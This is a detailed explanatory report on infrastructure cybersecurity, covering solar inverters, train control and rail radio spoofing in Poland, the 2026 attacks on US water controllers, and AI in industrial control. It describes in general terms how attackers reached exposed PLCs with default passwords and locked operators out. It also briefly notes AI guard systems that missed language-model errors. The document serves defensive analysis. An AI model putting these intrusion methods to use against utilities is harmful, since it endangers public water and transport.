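A command that can wait is easy to protect. Suppliers lose almost nothing if a disconnection order needs two weeks' notice, a second signature and a place in a daily quota, so there is little excuse for leaving these limits out of a meter. Rerouting power has to happen within minutes, perhaps in the middle of the night, which is too soon for a second organisation to approve it. But the switches that need to act together are on neighbouring lines, so a utility can let them act immediately and still keep each group separate from the rest.

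Inverters receive commands from the grid operator and software updates from the manufacturer. The operator's command to reduce output is urgent, but it only has to reach the plants in that operator's area. A manufacturer's update may go to every country in Europe, but it can usually wait, so the manufacturer could send it out in stages. If Huawei updated one inverter in a hundred and then watched them for a few days, a mistake would affect at most 0.8 gigawatts, far less than the grid lost without trouble in 2023. Staged updates are poorly suited to urgent security patches, since the other 99% of inverters stay exposed in the meantime.

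Releasing updates in stages also won't stop a patient attacker. DNV warns that hidden code could stay inactive until a particular date, by which time the update would be on every inverter. Owners can't rely on a limit inside the inverter either if that limit is software the manufacturer can replace, rather than a physical device like a fuse on a power line.

The remaining option is to avoid having so many inverters from one company in the same region. The European Commission has taken a step toward this by restricting EU funding for projects with inverters from countries it considers high-risk, including China. The restrictions will probably not affect most rooftop systems. The IEA estimates that buying from a company based elsewhere adds just under 2% to the cost of a large solar plant. For small systems, it adds 3 to 4% with the most common type of inverter and about 20% with the types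 that work with a home battery or sit behind individual panels. Hackers can still break into the computers of a company based elsewhere, so the extra money protects best if owners spread it over several manufacturers.

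## Automatic braking on railways

American railways let a computer apply the brakes when the driver doesn't, because a train heading for a red signal may have only seconds before it is too late to stop. The system, called positive train control (PTC), relies on software, radio and central servers. The case that it saves lives is stronger than it is for remote-controlled meters or inverters. Railways also use some very simple remote controls, which strangers have used to derail trams and halt trains.

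### How positive train control stops a train

A freight train can need more than a kilometre to stop, so a driver who brakes only after seeing an obstacle may be too late. Railways therefore put a yellow signal before each red one, but the driver still has to notice the yellow signal and slow down. Positive train control (PTC) brakes the train automatically if the driver doesn't. The Federal Railroad Administration (2020), the American rail safety regulator, lists four kinds of accident that PTC should prevent: collisions between trains, derailments caused by speeding, trains entering a stretch of track where people are working, and trains running through a switch left in the wrong position.

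The computer in the locomotive first determines the train's position. *Positive Train Control (PTC) Study* (Hooey, Marfise and colleagues, 2021), a NASA analysis of problems that train crews reported, explains that some versions of PTC use GPS for this and others read transponders along the track. The computer compares the position with data on the line's signals, switches and speed limits. Trackside equipment reports by radio whether the next signal is red, and central servers, known as the back office, send data on temporary speed limits and work zones. The computer then calculates the train's stopping distance. It warns the driver as the margin runs out and applies the brakes if the driver does not slow down.

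Suppose the train is travelling at speed *v*, its brakes take *t* seconds to take hold, and they then slow it by *a* metres per second every second. Its stopping distance is

*d* = *v* × *t* + *v*² / (2*a*).

A train moving at 22 metres per second (about 50 mph), with a ten-second delay before braking and a deceleration of 0.2 metres per second squared, travels 220 metres during the delay and 1,210 metres while braking, so it needs 1,430 metres to stop. A heavier train that slows at half that rate needs 2,640 metres. At half the speed, the first train needs only about 410 metres. The computer therefore has to account for the particular train, or it would brake a light one as early as the heaviest.

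A much simpler device can also stop a train at a red signal. On the New York subway, a metal arm beside the track rises when the signal is red and opens a brake valve on any train that passes. No software can override the arm, but it acts only when the train reaches the signal, so the track beyond has to stay empty for the train's stopping distance. That is practical on a subway, where trains are alike and stop quickly. On a freight line, it could mean keeping more than two and a half kilometres clear beyond every signal. The arm also can't enforce a speed limit that a dispatcher set that morning.

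PTC has a large attack surface but limited authority, since it can stop a train but can't drive one. If an intruder disabled it, the driver would still have the ordinary signals, so a collision would usually also require a mistake by the driver. If the intruder sent false data instead, the train would most likely stop for no reason.

### Chatsworth and the law that followed

On 12 September 2008 a Metrolink commuter train collided head-on with a freight train on a single track near Chatsworth, California. The dispatcher had set the switches so that the freight train could pull into a siding while the commuter train waited at a red signal, according to Belfer Center's *The result of 50 years of NTSB investigations and advocacy*. The commuter train's driver passed a flashing yellow signal, a solid yellow one and then the red one. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates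 American transport accidents, reported in *Collision of Metrolink Train 111 with Union Pacific Train LOF65-12* that he was sending text messages. The crash killed 25 people, including him, and ambulances took 102 others to hospital.

Metrolink already had a safeguard against inattentive drivers, without using a computer. The driver had to call out each signal by radio, and the conductor had to repeat back any signal other than "clear". The driver called the flashing yellow, though the conductor did not remember hearing it, and neither man called the solid yellow. The check began with the driver, so it was weakest when he was not paying attention.

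In 2005 the Federal Railroad Administration issued rules that allowed railways to install computerised train control but did not require it because of the cost, according to the agency's *Positive Train Control Systems* (2014). Within weeks of Chatsworth, Congress made positive train control (PTC) compulsory through the Rail Safety Improvement Act. The law covers main lines with regular passenger trains and busy freight lines that carry poisonous gases. It gave railways until the end of 2015 to comply, but Congress extended the deadline twice, according to Carrier Management (2023). In February 2018 the NTSB's chairman, Sumwalt (2018), told Congress that since the law passed the board had investigated 22 accidents that PTC could have prevented, in which 23 people died.

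The 41 railways required to install PTC finished on 29 December 2020, two days before the final deadline. PTC was then running on all 57,536 route miles the law covered. The federal government provided about $3.4 billion in grants and loans to railways that asked for help, which is only part of the total cost.

### What the count of preventable deaths can show

The NTSB (2021) lists 154 accidents it investigated that positive train control (PTC) could have prevented, from Darien, Connecticut, in 1969 to Carey, Ohio, in 2019. Board member Jennifer Homendy, quoted in Trains (2021), said those accidents killed 305 people and injured 6,883.

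After each crash, National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigators establish what went wrong and then consider whether positive train control (PTC) would have intervened in time. For Chatsworth, the NTSB (2010) found that a fully implemented system would have stopped the commuter train before the red signal. This finding is hard to dispute, because PTC is designed to stop trains at red signals, but it assumes that the system would have been switched on and working.

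The count therefore somewhat overstates what a real system would have achieved, and it does not account for accidents that PTC might cause. It also leaves out crashes that the NTSB did not investigate, which lowers the total. It does not measure how much safer railways have become since 2020. A few bad crashes make up much of the total, and Chatsworth alone accounts for 8% of the deaths, so several years without a disaster would be weak evidence that railways had become safer.

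The 305 deaths in fifty years average about six a year. If PTC prevented all such deaths for twenty years, the $3.4 billion of federal support alone would come to about $28 million per death prevented. American transport regulators usually value preventing a death at somewhat more than $10 million. The calculation leaves out nearly 140 injuries a year and the damage to trains, but also the railways' own spending. The regulator therefore had a reason to hesitate before 2008. PTC is strong evidence that added computation can save lives, but weaker evidence that it does so cheaply.

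Better figures may come from the railways' own records. Railways now report how often PTC intervened and can reasonably be assumed to have prevented an accident, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Quarterly Reports of Positive Train Control System Performance* (2024). Each case is still a judgement, since the driver might have braked a moment later, but it involves a working system and a train that was really in danger.

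### When the braking system itself fails

In 2023 PTC failed to start up properly on about 236 passenger trains and 894 freight trains, or about three trains a day, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Positive Train Control Systems* (2024). Railways also reported eight outages that affected several trains at once. A train whose PTC doesn't start generally may not leave, so a computer fault can strand passengers even when the track, signals and brakes are all working.

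The regulator proposed letting trains run for 24 hours after a wider outage, subject to speed limits, and then only at restricted speed, which is slow enough to stop short of anything the driver can see. Railways strongly supported the proposal, but unions feared it would delay repairs. In the meantime, the regulator can give permission case by case. When the PTC servers of two Florida railways went down on 5 December 2025, the regulator let them run without PTC for three days under speed limits (Federal Railroad Administration, *Brightline Trains Florida’s and Florida East Coast Railway’s Requests to Operate*, 2025).

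PTC also fails while trains are moving. Hooey and colleagues interviewed 40 railway employees who had reported a problem with it, and 27 said it had not worked as intended. In the most worrying case, it failed to stop a train at a stop signal. Because all 40 had reported a problem, the figures do not show how common such failures are.

Two of the 40 had been relying on PTC to warn them of a temporary speed limit on a stretch where PTC was out of service, even though their bulletins listed the outage and they had discussed it before setting off. Bainbridge's warning about operators of automated plants evidently applies to train drivers too. This also makes it less reassuring that a driver can take over if an intruder disables PTC, especially if the display looks normal.

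### Simple controls that obey strangers

In January 2008 police in the Polish city of Łódź caught a 14-year-old who had been changing the tram network's points, the movable rails that send a tram one way or the other. *Hacking Trains* (2008) explains that drivers normally set the points from their cabs, and the boy had built a device that could do the same. iTnews' *Teenager hacks Polish tram system* reports that one driver tried to turn right, but his tram went left, and its rear car came off the rails and hit a passing tram. Another derailment injured 12 people. The police spokesman in Dark Reading's *Boy operates public trams 'like a giant train set,' causing four derailments* said that four trams derailed in all and that passengers on others were hurt when the drivers braked hard.

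Polish trains have a similar weakness in an emergency system called radio-stop. A railway worker who sees danger can send a radio signal that halts nearby trains. On the night of 25 August 2023, somebody sent a false signal near Szczecin. CFTS's *Unauthorized interference in railway operations causing train stoppages increases in Poland* reports that more than 20 trains stopped at about 11:30 p.m. and that traffic resumed at around 2 a.m. Similar signals followed elsewhere over the next few days, and 25 passenger trains stopped in four regions on 29 August. Radio Gdańsk's *False emergency signals halt trains across Poland* (2023) reports that nearly 100 trains were stopped or delayed over the first weekend.

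Some of the signals reportedly had the Russian national anthem playing in the background. But police arrested two men in Białystok, one of them a serving Polish police officer, according to *Poland investigates further cases of railway disruptions*. TVN24's *Another series of train stoppages due to false alarms* reports that the railway company said passengers were in no danger.

American freight trains have a radio link that can do more harm. Each train used to end in a caboose, where a crew member could apply the brakes from the rear. Railways replaced the caboose with a box on the last wagon that reports the brake pressure to the driver by radio and can apply the brakes by releasing air from the back of the brake pipe. This makes trains safer because the rear wagons brake sooner. On a train two kilometres long, if a pressure change travels along the pipe at 250 metres a second, the last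 wagon starts braking eight seconds after the first. When air escapes from both ends, every wagon starts braking within four seconds. The box can also brake the rear wagons when a valve left closed halfway along the train has cut them off from the driver's brake.

In July 2025 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, warned in *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol* that an attacker could send false brake commands to the end-of-train device. These commands might stop the train suddenly or make its brakes fail. The messages carry a checksum, a number that reveals whether interference has garbled them but doesn't prove who sent them. CISA knew of no attack that had used this weakness, which attackers can't exploit over the internet.

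According to the headline of SecurityWeek's *Train Brakes Can Be Hacked Over Radio*, the industry had known about the problem for 20 years. When CISA revised its warning in September 2025, the radio link was still in use and the railways' trade association was working on a replacement. Siemens, one of the manufacturers, plans no software fix because the weakness is in the protocol all the manufacturers share.

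A shared protocol is slow to change because the equipment at both ends of the train has to change together. If railways replaced half the locomotive units and half the rear boxes, and paired them at random, only a quarter of trains would have the new equipment at both ends. Until the rest were replaced, the new units would have to work with the old ones.

### Why the remedy is more computation

Old equipment often has no way to check who sent a command. Simplifying these three links would not add that check, so they need authentication. In one common method, the sender and the receiver share a secret key. The sender's computer combines the key with the command and a running count to produce a short code. The receiver makes the same calculation and obeys only if the codes match. A stranger can't produce the code without the key, and the count prevents a recorded command from being used again.

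This takes a processor at each end, a safe place to store the key, and some way to replace a key that leaks. It also adds a new failure, because a receiver with the wrong key will reject a genuine command. If Polish railway staff sent 200 genuine emergency signals a year and the check wrongly rejected one in a thousand, one real emergency call would go unanswered every five years on average. Whether that is acceptable depends on how often strangers send false signals and how much harm the resulting delays do. The choice is much easier for tram points, because a false command can derail a tram, while a driver whose genuine command fails can stop.

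Łódź could also have used a simpler protection, a lock that holds the points still whenever a tram is on them. The first tram's rear car went off the rails, as would happen if the points moved while the tram was crossing them. The lock would prevent this no matter who sent the command. It would not have kept the tram from taking the wrong track, so the city would have needed authentication as well.

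Authentication does not protect against harmful instructions from an authorized sender. Zubrzycka-Wasil's *Crisis Management System on Rail Networks in Poland* describes a dispute over 30 Polish trains that would not run after a competitor of their manufacturer had serviced them. Hackers hired by the competitor examined the onboard software and concluded that the manufacturer might have programmed the trains to break down, for example after ten days at a rival's workshop. Poland's audit office, where Zubrzycka-Wasil works, did not investigate the allegation. If the allegation is true, a valid signature would only have confirmed that the software came from the manufacturer.

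### When stopping a train does harm

A false command to stop usually does limited harm because a stopped train is in a safe state. Unlike a reactor that has been shut down, it needs no cooling, and the signals should keep other trains away from it. The false stop commands near Szczecin delayed people by a couple of hours at night. The harm is not limited in this way if a false command moves the points or disables the brakes, or if it affects a water plant's supply, which has no safe state.

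Getting to the safe state can be dangerous. Standing passengers fall when a train brakes hard, as the injuries in Łódź showed. On a long freight train, wagons that are still rolling can push into those already braking with enough force to derail some of them. A computer can avoid most of this danger by braking early and gradually, but someone sending a false emergency command has no reason to do so.

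A tunnel is a bad place to stop a burning train, because smoke collects and passengers may have to walk a long way to get out. So some railways let the driver override a passenger's emergency brake and carry on to the exit. An automatic system that the driver can't override takes away that option.

In wartime, stopping the trains may be the attacker's whole aim. The Polish railways are the main route for military aid to Ukraine, according to an Associated Press report reposted on a railway forum (BEAUSABRE, 2023, *Polish Rail Network Disrupted By Fake Radio Signals*). A delay that only annoys commuters could also hold up ammunition, and the attacker can send the signal again once the trains are moving.

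Even so, a breakdown in the modern equipment caused a much larger stoppage in Poland. On 17 March 2022, three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, electronic traffic control systems failed in 13 of the network's 23 railway departments. Zubrzycka-Wasil reports that 1,328 trains were delayed, many by more than two hours, and 457 were withdrawn from service. She describes it as a failure rather than an attack, but an intruder who could cause the same failure would disrupt far more traffic than someone with a radio, who can only reach trains within range.

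A railway that has to run without its electronics can move trains slowly, with drivers watching the track ahead. American rules cap this restricted speed at 20 mph, or about 32 kilometres an hour. At that speed, a supply train that normally covers 300 kilometres in four hours would take more than nine.

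## The 2026 attacks on American water utilities

Unlike a train, a water plant can't stop for long without harm, but a full water tower gives staff time to restart it. In late July 2026, attackers interfered with control equipment at more than 30 water systems in Minnesota and at utilities in other states. They got in over the internet, often through controllers with a factory password or none at all. Most customers kept their water, largely because towers held a reserve and staff could work the pumps by hand. But some utilities lost pressure, and some told customers to boil their water. Disconnecting the controllers from the internet would have stopped attacks of this kind. Many towns had connected them because they have too few staff to visit every pump. A utility that stays disconnected for months also faces new problems.

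### Braham and Plymouth

Braham, Minnesota, has about 1,700 residents and two public works employees. On the morning of 27 July, an operator found that the pump at the treatment plant wasn't working. CBS News' *Cyberattack briefly shuts down Braham water plant* reports that the city announced at 9:34 a.m. that the plant was offline for an unknown reason. Attackers had shut down the operating controls, which stopped both the well and the treatment plant. *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town's water plant* (Stengle and Tucker, 2026) reports that for a time the city could supply only the water in its tower. The city asked residents to use as little water as possible while the crew isolated the affected system, restored a backup and restarted the plant. The attack did no physical damage and did not affect water quality.

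Published accounts give different lengths for the outage, mostly because people timed different things. Mayor Nate George said the crew restarted the plant within about 90 minutes, according to Straight Arrow News' *Officials suspect Iran is behind cyberattacks on Minnesota’s water*. The city announced the recovery just under two hours after its first post. Both can be right if the plant restarted at about 11:00 and the city announced it before 11:30. The "few hours" in Stengle and Tucker's report refers to the request to save water.

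The state dates the whole attack to Sunday 26 and Monday 27 July, so WaterWorld's *Multiple Minnesota water utilities investigate coordinated cyberattack* is almost certainly mistaken in putting Braham's outage on Monday 13 July. The FBI counts incidents that utilities have reported since 27 July, which fits the state's dates if utilities hit on the Sunday called the FBI on the Monday.

ASIS International's *OT Cybersecurity Experts Call for More Controls, Grants* (2026) reports that officials in Plymouth, a city of about 80,000 near Minneapolis, found compromised programmable logic controllers (PLCs) at two water towers and 14 lift stations, which pump sewage uphill from low ground. Staff disconnected the devices from the mobile phone network and ran the sites by hand. The city restored communications by Tuesday afternoon, and water levels and quality did not suffer.

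Two smaller places, South St. Paul and Maple Plain, also kept their services running after attackers affected their automated controls, according to The Hacker News. Maple Plain declared a local emergency. The state's figure of more than 30 systems counts every system where investigators confirmed malicious activity, whether or not service was disrupted. Officials have publicly described only one complete plant shutdown in Minnesota, at Braham.

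### How the attackers locked operators out

The FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) describes attacks on two models of small controller made by Rockwell Automation, the MicroLogix 1100 and 1400. The attackers found controllers that anyone on the internet could reach. Many such controllers go online through a cellular modem, which connects a remote pump to the mobile phone network.

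The attackers changed the controller's IP address, the number other computers use to find it, so the control room kept trying the old address and got no answer. They also set a password that the operators didn't know. Rockwell Automation's *Restoring Access to MicroLogix 1400 and MicroLogix 1100 Controllers* (2026) notes that many of the affected controllers reportedly had no password before the attacks. The attackers therefore didn't need a software flaw, and patching would not have kept them out.

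The effect on the water depended on what the controller did. The utility lost a reading if the controller only reported the level in a tower, but a pump might stop if the controller ran it. The FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) say the harm also depended on the controller's model and on whether staff could switch to manual operation.

A technician has to visit each site to undo the change. On the MicroLogix 1400, the technician switches off the power, disconnects the battery, and switches the controller on and off again, which erases the unknown password along with the pump's program. The technician then types in the address on the controller's small screen and loads the program from a copy kept elsewhere. The MicroLogix 1100 needs a special serial cable. If each site took an hour, including the drive, one technician would need two working days for 16 sites, the number attackers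 reached in Plymouth. A utility without a copy of its program would have to write a new one.

Minnesota has not confirmed that its utilities used these controllers, and by the end of July the FBI and EPA had not named the seven states in their alert. But state investigators said their cases resembled what federal agencies had seen elsewhere, and the timing and symptoms match.

The attacks could have been much worse. At least one utility found altered programs in its controllers at several sites. Five days before the attack on Braham, federal agencies updated a warning about a separate campaign, which they attributed to hackers affiliated with Iran. In that campaign, attackers falsified what operators saw on their screens and disabled alarms and automatic shutdowns, much as Stuxnet did at Natanz. A utility whose screens look normal may learn that something is wrong from its customers, whereas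 it would know within the hour if it couldn't reach its controller.

A smaller case in Michigan shows how much the attackers could have done without altering any program. *Cyberattack knocks water well offline in Brown City, Michigan* (Topping, 2026) reports from the city's council minutes that attackers came in through a cellular connection and changed a network address, and that one well produced nothing for about two hours. The city manager told the council that the attackers could switch the well pumps on and off but got no further, and warned that this alone could damage the motors. The well came back undamaged. A thermal cut-out or a simple timer that enforced a pause between starts would have limited any damage. The low harm in July is evidence partly of good preparation and partly of how little the attackers did with their access.

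### The other states and the question of Iran

The known scale of the attacks grew over the summer. Michigan reported attacks on nine systems, all of which were operating "safely", according to Scripps News' *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks* (2026). *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (McLaughlin, 2026) also reports outages in New Jersey. By late August, CISA had counted more than 100 water systems targeted in July, according to TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026*. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, counted a similar number in at least 12 states and could map 55 of them, according to Báo Mới's *Tin tặc nhắm vào hơn 100 cơ sở cấp nước Mỹ*. The total is fewer than one in a thousand American water systems.

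Intelligence officials told several newspapers that Iran, at war with the United States since the end of February, was probably responsible. They cited the disruptive nature of the attacks and the lack of a ransom demand. Investigators called the assessment preliminary. President Trump rejected it and blamed Minnesota's government. The think tank's study, *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems* (Musheno, 2026), calls the attacks Iranian in its title. But in November, NDTV's *Iran Dials Up Cyber Attack Pressure, Targets Supermarkets, Water Systems* still reported only suspected links.

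A utility can decide how to protect its pumps without knowing who carried out the July attacks. Almost anybody could have done it, since the attacks required only a way to find exposed controllers and, at most, a factory password. If Iran was responsible, the same attackers may return with the methods described in the earlier warning.

### What the towers and crews could do

A water tower works without software or electricity. The weight of the water pushes it through the pipes, and the pressure in pascals is

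*p* = 1,000 × 9.8 × *h*,

where *h* is the height of the water in metres above the tap. Water 30 metres up gives about 294,000 pascals, or three times the pressure of the atmosphere, which is plenty for a kitchen tap. An intruder who stops the pump can stop the tower from refilling but can't take away the pressure of the water already in it.

Braham's tower usually holds enough water for two days. At an average rate of use, a 90-minute outage would have drained about 3% of that, so the two employees had plenty of time. They might have less during a fire. If residents use 100 gallons each a day, two days' supply is 340,000 gallons, and firefighters drawing 1,000 gallons a minute would use more than a third of it in two hours. The tower also doesn't help if the water going into it is bad, for instance because an intruder has changed a chemical dose.

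There is less time to respond when sewage pumps fail, because the only reserve at a lift station is the empty space in its well, which can fill within hours. If the figures for the imaginary town with fifty sewage pumps apply, Plymouth would need three people to run its 14 stations by hand in dry weather and ten in heavy rain. Plymouth's wells may fill faster or slower than those in the example, but the city was probably lucky that it had to run the stations by hand for only a day or so.

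Cutting the cellular links was an easy decision at that point. A utility normally loses its alarms and remote control when it does this, but the attackers had already taken much of that away. Cutting the links stopped them from sending more commands, but did not undo their changes to passwords and addresses.

In some places, none of this was enough. Utilities reported flooding and lost pressure to the FBI. When pressure falls, untreated groundwater can seep into the pipes through cracks and loose joints, so utilities often tell people to boil their water until tests come back clean. CISA said operators had issued boil-water notices in a number of cases, according to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive.

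The clearest named example is in Clayton County, near Atlanta, where a pump station failed overnight, the pressure dropped and officials told residents to boil their water. The cause was still unsettled in August. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia water systems were hacked. Were minicomputers the way in?* (2026) reports that the water authority was awaiting findings and could not confirm that anyone had tampered with its controllers. A water tower protects only the customers it can reach by gravity, and for those who depend on a pump, pressure starts to fall as soon as the pump stops.

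Operators can also work by hand for much longer than they did in Braham. In March 2026, ransomware disabled the SCADA system at the water plant in Minot, North Dakota, which serves about 80,000 people. Operators read the gauges by hand for 16 hours, and the city took more than two weeks to get a new server running, according to The National Law Review's *Water Treatment Facility Downed with Ransomware Attack* (2026). As in Braham, the plant maintained its water supply and quality.

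### Why small towns connected their pumps

The United States has about 151,000 water systems, and roughly a third of them serve residential communities year-round, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Several states report cyberattacks as spy agencies suspect Iran is targeting water* (2026). Many of these systems are tiny. Cavendish, Vermont, has two operators for its water and sewage, and one of them told McLaughlin it was scary to be "the only door" between the Iranians and the town's water.

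With so few people, remote access replaces a lot of driving. If a visit takes half an hour including the drive, as in the example of the fifty pumps, checking the 16 sites attacked in Plymouth once a day takes eight hours, a full working day. Braham's plant has been off the internet since the attack, and nobody can change anything in it without being inside. George said that either another employee or new security technology would strain the budget, according to the University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026).

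Some operators have stayed offline because of the same burdens. Brandon Huston of the Minnesota Wastewater Operators Association told McLaughlin that he loves technology but has kept remote access out of his own wastewater system because keeping it secure would take too much time, money and expertise.

As a middle course, the FBI and EPA recommend taking the controllers off the open internet and requiring anyone working remotely to log in first to a secure gateway, a well-protected computer that passes on only permitted connections. A private mobile network can keep outsiders from finding the modem, though the attack in Poland went through a private network whose devices could all connect to one another.

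Whether a gateway is cheaper than visiting depends on how many sites it serves. The table uses a labor cost of $40 an hour and one half-hour visit to each site a day. The last row refers to Robert Lee of Dragos's remark to McLaughlin that the country would have to accept something like 15 cents more on the water bill. The row is based on the generous assumption that every resident pays a separate monthly bill.

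| | Braham | Plymouth |
|---|---|---|
| Sites attacked | 1 plant | 16 |
| Hours of visits a year | 183 | 2,920 |
| Cost of visits a year | $7,300 | $117,000 |
| Raised by 15 cents a month per resident | $3,060 | $144,000 |

A gateway would save Braham money over daily visits only if it cost less than $7,300 a year, including the pay of whoever keeps it up to date. The real limit is lower, because staff would visit the plant regularly anyway. Plymouth could spend up to $117,000 and still save money. Braham also has a water tower, so a pump that stops just after the daily visit does no harm before the next one, whereas a lift station in Plymouth would overflow. The smaller town is less able to afford a gateway, but it can also do without one more easily, as long as its two employees are not both ill in the same week. A simple alarm that phones them when the level is low, and accepts no commands,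 would replace most of what they have lost.

The easiest protection is a good password, which takes a few minutes to set on each controller. Many controllers lacked one, partly because contractors had set up the equipment for the utilities, often with default passwords and sometimes without leaving a record of the modem. The FBI and EPA warn that when a contractor builds the same network for many customers, an attacker who succeeds against one can repeat the attack on the rest. The company that supports Brown City's controls also worked for two other Michigan communities that attackers hit this summer, although Topping stresses that no agency has linked the three incidents or said that anybody broke into the company. Even with better passwords, a contractor running one gateway for thirty towns could create the same problem again.

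No one has required the utilities to fix this. The Biden administration tried to require cybersecurity audits in 2023, but three states and some industry groups sued, and the EPA withdrew the requirement. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, has since asked Congress for at least $3 billion in grants for state and local cybersecurity, some of it for manual controls and physical safety mechanisms at water plants. Split evenly among the 50,000 or so residential water systems, $3 billion would provide $60,000 each, but schools, hospitals and county offices would also seek some of the money.

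Meanwhile, much of the equipment has remained exposed to the internet. The security company Securin could still reach 791 MicroLogix 1400 controllers online on 17 November, according to TechRadar's *'We need to stop confusing compliance with security'*. The figure doesn't show how many of them run water pumps. Another security company, Forescout, found that seven in ten exposed units were on mobile networks. Both companies sell security products, but others can easily check whether a controller is exposed.

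### Running in isolation for weeks or months

Even before the attacks, CISA had asked for far more than passwords. In May 2026 it launched CI Fortify, a planning programme for water, energy, transport and communications. CISA asks operators to prepare for a crisis in which they can't rely on the internet, the phone network or their suppliers, and be able to run safely while cut off "for weeks to months", as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive. The idea came from Australia, where the Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025) set the period at three months.

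Braham's stored water covers two days of the three months. A tower gives the staff time to disconnect the plant and start running it by hand, but they then have to treat and pump water without outside help for the rest of that period.

The operator first lists its critical customers, such as a hospital or a military base, and decides how much water they need each day. It then identifies the smallest set of equipment that can deliver that amount. A town might decide to keep one well, the disinfection equipment and the tower, and to do without the billing system and the online usage charts. This is close to Danzig's test of the core mission, but the operator applies it to an emergency instead of everyday operations.

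Next, the operator maps every connection into that equipment and builds points where it can cut each one. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026), a more detailed guide to isolation that the agency wrote with CISA and other partners, suggests cutting connections in stages. In its example of an imaginary electricity company, staff first lose access from home, then remote access from the office. The company then disconnects its control network from its business network, drops its less important links to other companies' control networks, and finally cuts all remaining connections. It decides beforehand which event will trigger each stage and keeps a paper copy of the plan.

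Hidden dependencies are the hardest part of isolating a system. A control computer may get the time from a server in the office, or check an operator's password against a list kept there, and nobody notices until the two are disconnected. The guide recommends testing the isolation of all vital systems together, because testing one alone may not reveal that it depends on another. For a water utility, this means running on its own wells, clocks and staff for a while when nothing is wrong, and paying for the extra shifts.

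Complete isolation may be impossible for scattered sites like Plymouth's lift stations. For these sites, the guide recommends strong encryption on a separate device, because it advises against relying on the encryption built into control equipment. It also recommends treating the phone company's network as potentially hostile. Such a device is more or less a secure gateway, so a town that can't afford one can't follow this part of the guide either.

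### What isolation costs

A plant that goes offline stops receiving software updates. Unpatched flaws matter less while it stays offline, because fewer people can reach them. But when it reconnects after three months, its software still has every flaw discovered in the meantime, unless someone has brought the patches in by hand.

People would probably bring files into an isolated plant on a USB stick, which is how Stuxnet may have reached Natanz. The guide warns that isolated plants use more removable media and that the computers that scan it for malware may be out of date. An operator who goes offline to escape remote attackers therefore has to be stricter about what people bring into the plant.

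A security company that monitored the network remotely can also no longer see it, and a small utility has nobody on staff to take over. A data diode can keep readings flowing out, but the guide warns that operators can install one badly. Many programs wait for an acknowledgement before sending more data, and a diode blocks that acknowledgement, so the program may stall.

The manufacturer's engineers can't log in to help either. The law firm Crowell & Moring tells operators to expect to lose vendor support, remote monitoring and cloud-hosted tools all at once. The trade site TechInformed also lists software licensing as an obstacle, since a program that checks its licence online may not run. If utilities across a region isolate their systems in the same week, they will also compete for the same few technicians and for fuel and treatment chemicals. Staff will have to pass on the information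 that computers used to exchange automatically, which they can do only if they still know how.

How much of this becomes standard practice depends partly on NIST, which published its general guide to OT security in September 2023. In January 2026 NIST began revising the guide to include lessons learned since then. NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) set a deadline of 23 February, three months before CI Fortify and five months before the attacks, so commenters in the first round could not draw on either.

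### An intruder who is already inside

Duncan Greatwood, who runs the security company Xage, objected that attackers often get in through trusted connections or stolen passwords well before a crisis begins. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational* quotes him as saying that without control inside the network, "isolation on its own is not enough". His company sells that kind of control, but he is right, because disconnecting a controller doesn't remove malware that is already on it.

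Isolation still limits attackers a good deal. The attackers in Ukraine opened breakers by moving the dispatchers' cursors, which they could not have done without a connection. Malware left behind in an isolated system can only follow instructions its makers wrote in advance, and they cannot see how the staff respond.

CISA also pairs isolation with recovery. It tells operators to assume that attackers may already have some access to their control networks, to keep backups, and to practise replacing equipment or switching to manual control. Under the original Australian guidance, operators should be able to rebuild vital systems completely, especially in case an intruder acted before the isolation or left something set to go off after it. They should also store spare equipment where staff can get at it quickly.

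The July attacks are a fair, small-scale test of this reasoning. After Plymouth cut its cellular links, the intruders could do nothing more, but any password they had set was still in the controller. Only erasing the controller and loading a clean program would remove it. The FBI and EPA say operators should check the backup before loading it, since an intruder who got in months ago may have altered the program before anyone copied it.

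Braham had a backup at hand and was running again within two hours. If a town's only backup is on its contractor's laptop, its crew has to wait for the contractor, who may have a dozen other towns to restore that morning.

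## Artificial intelligence inside industrial control systems

Much of the AI in power stations, factories and waterworks forecasts demand or identifies machines that may soon break, and a person decides what to do. Other AI systems control equipment directly. In December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries advised owners to limit such control and to keep language models out of safety decisions. Engineers also have a compromise that predates today's AI, in which a complicated controller runs the plant until it nears a limit and a simple one then takes over. This works very well for limits that somebody can state in advance, such as the rim of a tank, but does much less against harms nobody thought of. In recent experiments, language models made mistakes that their guards did not catch.

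### Advice and commands

Electricity companies have long used statistics to plan maintenance and forecast demand. According to Huffman (2025), in *TAIGR*, newer AI also learns from records of how operators ran the grid, predicts outages and suggests how to respond. Andrew Bochman of Idaho National Laboratory told Huffman that AI can recommend "actions that human experts would know not to take". An operator can reject a bad suggestion only if she recognises it, so this safeguard depends on the utility still employing such experts. Some newer protection relays go beyond suggestions and use AI to automate certain controls.

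Huffman writes for the laboratory, which set up the TAIGR programme to test AI on its own full-scale power grid. In August 2025 the programme was still developing its testing methods. At its first workshop, companies eager to sell AI tools for the grid admitted that they had no systematic way to evaluate the risks.

Engineers often use the Purdue model to sort a plant's equipment into levels, from sensors and valves at level 0 to the company's business computers at levels 4 and 5. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which eight other agencies co-wrote, gives examples of AI at each level.

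| Level | Equipment | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves, motors | Readings serve as training data for models |
| 1 | PLCs and other local controllers | Small, ready-trained models detect anomalies, balance loads and hold a known safe state |
| 2 | SCADA and operators' screens | Models spot early signs of faulty equipment and alert the operator |
| 3 | Monitoring and records for the whole site | Models predict maintenance needs and recommend actions |
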